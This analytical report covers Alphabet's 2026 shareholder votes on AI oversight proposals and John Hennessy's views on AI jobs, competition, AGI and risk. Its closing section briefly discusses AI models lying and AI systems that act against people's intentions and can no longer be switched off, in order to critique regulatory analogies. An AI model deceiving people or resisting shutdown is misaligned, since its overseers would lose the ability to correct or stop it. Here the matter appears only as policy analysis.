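The proposal failed at the meeting on June 5, 2026, with 3.73% of the vote. Hennessy received 85.01%, which was low but slightly above his 83.35% in 2025. These figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, which takes its vote totals from the form Alphabet filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on June 11.

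Because Page and Brin hold most of the votes, the official percentages are a poor measure of what other shareholders thought. Removing the founders' votes gives a rough correction. Page's shares carried about 3.89 billion votes and Brin's 3.59 billion, or 7.48 billion together. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on the proposal, counting abstentions. If both founders voted all their shares against it, other shareholders cast about 4.89 billion votes, including all 461 million in favor, so support among them was about 9.4%.

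Hennessy received 10.52 billion votes. Subtracting the founders' 7.48 billion leaves 3.04 billion, or 62% of the votes that other shareholders cast.

Alphabet does not publish how the founders voted, but the totals make it almost certain that both supported the board. Only 461 million votes favored the AI proposal, and 1.83 billion opposed Hennessy. Each founder has far more votes than either number, so neither can have cast his full holding against the board. Neither can have stayed away, because only 1.23 billion votes were missing from the meeting.

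*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* produces a larger correction because it removes every Class B vote, including those of smaller holders such as the venture capitalist and director John Doerr. The table compares the two methods and adds two other AI proposals from the same ballot.

| Item | Support as cast | Without the founders | Without any Class B votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hennessy's election | 85.0% | 62.1% | 53.8% |
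| AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| Report on the data used for AI | 12.2% | 30.9% | 37.6% |

About nine in ten of the votes not held by the founders also went against the defeated charter proposal or abstained. Outside shareholders gave much more support to the request for a report on AI data, made by the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group. They also gave more support to Vancity Investment Management's request for a third party to assess what more Alphabet could do about false information from its AI systems. The board called that assessment unnecessary, partly because the company already works with independent evaluators such as Apollo Research.

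Investors may prefer information to changes in a board's structure. The charter proposal also had a practical weakness, because it named the Audit Committee just after the board had moved legal and reputational risks to a different one. The proposal was not the main reason Alphabet created the Risk and Compliance Committee, since court documents show that the company had agreed to do so in April 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests instead that the proposal prompted the company to create the committee before the vote.

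The charter proposal doesn't explain most of the opposition to Hennessy either. Even if every shareholder who voted for it also voted against him, their votes would account for only a quarter of the votes he lost.

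## Hennessy on competition, risk and the pace of AI since 2024

Hennessy has said much more about AI since late 2024 than he did in February 2023, and mostly as an educator. He was the founding director of Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a graduate scholarship program at Stanford, and he sits on the advisory council of the university's AI institute, according to Stanford HAI's *John Hennessy*. His fullest statement is a December 2024 paper with eight co-authors. He then wrote an essay for the scholarship program, probably in January 2025, and spoke to a student newspaper about a year later.

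### The paper

In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues wanted researchers to work deliberately for the public good. They objected both to leaving AI to the market and to "government overregulation", and assumed that progress would continue or speed up.

Three of the nine authors held posts at Google or its parent: Hennessy; Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist; and David Patterson, a Google engineer who shared the Turing Award with Hennessy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, sat on the board of the AI company Inflection. Andy Konwinski had co-founded Perplexity, whose AI search service competes with Google's. The other four were the academics Finale Doshi-Velez, Sanmi Koyejo and Emma Pierson, and Pelonomi Moiloa, who runs a South African company that works on African languages. All nine wrote that the views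 were their own and not necessarily their employers'.

They recommended tools that make people more productive over tools that replace them, and they wanted AI to take on drudgery first. For example, an AI teacher's aide would handle grading and progress reports before it did any teaching. For high-stakes uses such as medicine, they wanted randomized trials before wide release and monitoring afterwards.

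They also set 18 milestones and planned a prize of at least $1 million for each. They worked out one prize in detail, for a course that lifts people out of low-paid work. To win, a course would have to take three to six months and raise the pay of workers earning $30,000 or less a year by at least $15,000. At least half of those who started would have to finish, and at least half of the finishers would have to get the raise. A course could therefore win if only a quarter of those who started got the raise, which suggests that existing programs do poorly. The prize money would come from people who had grown rich in computing.

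Cuéllar and colleagues suggested that careful use of existing law might settle 80% to 90% of AI's policy problems. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and US regulators already review medical devices that contain it. Cuéllar and colleagues wanted new rules for the gaps, such as requiring safety tests and backup systems where AI runs a power grid. They also proposed a partnership between government and industry to remove "bureaucratic roadblocks" and ensure safety.

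Google could easily accept most of this. But the paper also calls for AI audits with specified tests, and for a system that detects the use of copyrighted work and pays its owners, both of which would cost Google money. The Google connection is a bigger problem for the paper's estimate that AI uses less than a quarter of 1% of the world's electricity. That estimate relied on figures for AI's share of Google's data center electricity from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT, which came from an earlier study by Patterson, Dean and others.

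### The essay

*The role of leaders in shaping AI's transformative impact* most likely dates from early 2025, because Hennessy wrote it at the start of a new year and called the December 2024 paper recent. He addressed it to "future global leaders", especially the students in his program.

He asked them to balance optimism with caution. In health care, he thought AI should start with lower-risk work, such as paperwork and transcribing doctors' notes, and only later use a patient's whole medical history to guide treatment. He wanted the authorities to treat misuse of AI as seriously as any other unlawful activity, and leaders to guard against misuse and unintended harm through "active oversight". He also wanted leaders to "shift the narrative toward the possibilities AI opens", because he thought fears about jobs got too much attention.

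Hennessy's advice was least detailed on oversight. He did not say who should be responsible for it, or what they would have to find before stopping a product. He had chaired Alphabet's board for seven years by then, but he gave no example from that experience.

His emphasis had changed since February 2023, when he cited false and toxic answers to explain why Google had held back its chatbot. In the essay, he raises misinformation and bias only after the benefits, and he presents AI as part of the solution to both. He still advises some caution, suggesting that people begin with low-risk uses, but he no longer focuses on whether the technology is ready for release. Part of the change is probably due to the occasion, since a new-year message to students calls for more hope than an answer on stage about a rival's chatbot. Google also had AI products on the market by 2025, and the technology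 had improved.

In 2023 Hennessy called AI an "amplifier" of human ability, according to a transcript that Celesta Capital published, and the essay makes the same case in different words.

### What typists and pilots can tell us

Hennessy's evidence on jobs comes from the paper, which used US figures for 1970 to 2020. The number of typists fell by a factor of about 50 and telephone operators by about 300, while the number of programmers rose elevenfold and commercial airline pilots eightfold. The population grew by 60%, so there were about seven times as many programmers per person and five times as many pilots.

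Cuéllar and colleagues attributed the growth to elastic demand, where people buy much more of something when its price falls. Suppose new tools let each worker produce twice as much, and the price halves. If customers then buy three times as much, the industry needs 50% more workers. If they buy only one and a half times as much, it needs 25% fewer. American farming followed the second pattern, losing three-quarters of its jobs between 1940 and 2020.

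Hennessy left this condition out of the essay. Without it, his figures show only that some occupations grew while others shrank, and growth in programming did little for a typist who could not become a programmer. He also left out two of the paper's warnings, that retraining adults has a poor record and that college graduates have received most of the economic gains.

Even with the condition restored, the argument is incomplete because it assumes that people still have to do part of the work. Jet engines and autopilots made flying cheaper, but every airliner still needed pilots, so more flights meant more jobs. Americans also made far more telephone calls once switching became automatic, but this didn't create more work for operators because machines had taken over the whole task. Employment figures from before 2020 can't show whether AI will take over part of an occupation's work, as autopilots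 did, or all of it, as automatic exchanges did. Some of the occupations were also chosen for the paper because their numbers had changed "strikingly", so they are not a fair sample.

Hennessy thinks people should learn to do things with AI that it can't do as well alone. He told The Stanford Review that a physician with an AI assistant diagnoses better than either does separately, but the evidence is mixed. His own paper cited one study in which AI help raised clinicians' rate of correct skin cancer diagnoses from 81% to 86%, and another in which language models did better on their own. In the Stanford Review interview, he also said that student numbers might have peaked in computer science, the field that trains people for his best example of a growing occupation.

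### China, research money and a possible bubble

Hennessy probably gave the undated interview in the winter of 2025–26 or the spring of 2026. The student interviewer mentions a recent article about refilling a campus lake, which The Stanford Review published on November 18, 2025, and Hennessy describes the 2017 transformer paper as "eight or nine years old".

He mostly discussed competition between countries. Asked to compare China's coordinated national strategy with American entrepreneurship, he favored the American approach but worried that the United States was cutting research funding while China increased its own. He feared this would undermine innovation in the long run. He also wanted the United States to keep attracting talented foreigners, and noted that immigrants who first came as students lead both Alphabet and the chip company Nvidia.

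Hennessy said universities didn't need to build giant language models themselves but were falling behind in access to powerful computers, and he supported a large federal investment to fix this. As a Stanford professor, he has a stake in the matter, since American universities depend on federal research money. About a year earlier, he and his co-authors had deliberately not asked the government to pay for their prizes and research centers, although they did favor public investment in research infrastructure.

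He thought export controls, which limit the sale of advanced technology to rivals such as China, made sense in the short term but would give other countries a reason to develop their own technology and close the gap in the long term. This is a serious objection, but he didn't say how long the short term lasts, which a government would need to know when deciding whether to renew the controls. He preferred building up American chipmaking. He called the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chipmaking in the US, a step in the right direction, and regretted the cancellation of funding for Natcast, a nonprofit created to run a national chip research center. He thought money alone would not be enough, because chip factories run around the clock and American engineers are no longer used to working nights.

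Hennessy also said that the industry "may be in a bubble with respect to valuations", particularly those of private companies that had not yet found a workable business model. He did not think the technology itself was overrated. These views are consistent, since the internet changed the economy even though many investors in internet companies lost their money around 2000. He recalled a quick recovery after the weak companies failed, but the Nasdaq stock index took 15 years to regain its peak.

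Hennessy did not name any company as overvalued. His description fits Alphabet's younger competitors better than Alphabet, whose shares trade publicly and which had a profitable business long before ChatGPT. But Alphabet was selling AI chips to one of those competitors, Anthropic, and a crash would hurt it too.

### How far away is AGI?

Hennessy told The Stanford Review that the rate of progress was "simply stunning" and that AI was moving faster than any technology in his lifetime, as he had also said in 2023. But he thought we were "a long way from" an AGI that works at "the human expert level for really hard problems", and far from replacing all human functions. He gave no number of years, so it is unclear whether his estimate had changed since 2023.

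The 2024 paper offers one possible meaning of "expert". Cuéllar and colleagues described a scale on which an expert system outperforms more than 90% of people at a task. AGI also requires breadth, which AlphaGo lacked because it was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Cuéllar and colleagues then set AGI aside to concentrate on nearer-term uses.

AI could already solve some hard problems when he said this. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems.

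These were well-defined problems, though, and skill at solving them doesn't carry over evenly to other work. They were also written for talented teenagers, not working mathematicians, so the result didn't contradict what Hennessy said about experts.

Demis Hassabis disagrees with Hennessy about how far away AGI is. When Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026 because he wanted time to "focus on the big picture", he described AGI as "close at hand", the news agency ANI reported in *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026).

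Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that at the time of the announcement Google's next flagship model was behind schedule and several leading researchers had left for competitors. That gave Hassabis reason to sound confident. But he had also just spent three years in charge of Google's most advanced models, which gives his judgment more weight than that of Hennessy, who spoke as chair months earlier. The two men may not mean the same thing by AGI, and Hennessy may have changed his mind since.

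Nolan reported that Hennessy's co-author, Dean, has a new company, Discovery Loop, that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Hennessy had told his student interviewer that hypotheses could still come mainly from humans while AI sped up testing.

### Which risks he names

Hennessy has repeatedly named misinformation, bias and misuse as dangers of AI. In *Developing leaders*, a May 2026 podcast from Knight-Hennessy Scholars, he called AI "incredibly powerful" but open to misuse, and gave this as a reason the world needs better leaders. The 2024 paper adds that people trust AI too much, even when its answers are only partly right. For example, a radiologist may overlook a tumor because the software found others.

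Neither the essay nor the student interview discusses loss of control, the possibility that AI systems act against people's intentions and people can't stop or correct them. Cuéllar and colleagues came closer. They wanted methods to detect whether a model is lying, warned that large numbers of AI agents could behave unexpectedly, and saw human partners as a safeguard if a system "veer[ed] off course". But they did not consider what would happen if the safeguard failed. That limit was defensible for a paper on near-term uses, but less so because they expected progress to continue or speed up.

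Autonomous systems came up in Hennessy's conversation with the podcast host Stephen Ibaraki, probably in 2026. The topics listed in TBCY's *John L. Hennessy, Chairman of Alphabet Inc* include balanced regulation modeled on car safety, and the excitement and concern about agents such as OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks for a user.

The 2024 paper used the same comparison. In 1970 the US government created agencies to set safety and emissions standards for every carmaker, which individual companies might have found difficult to do alone. The same reasoning applies to AI, because a company that delays a product for safety can lose customers to one that doesn't, as Google found with its chatbot. But car regulators could learn from crashes because each did limited damage and the cars could be recalled, whereas AI regulators would not get that chance with a system that people could no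 longer switch off. Hassabis has called for "urgent action" in the "precious window before AGI arrives", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.
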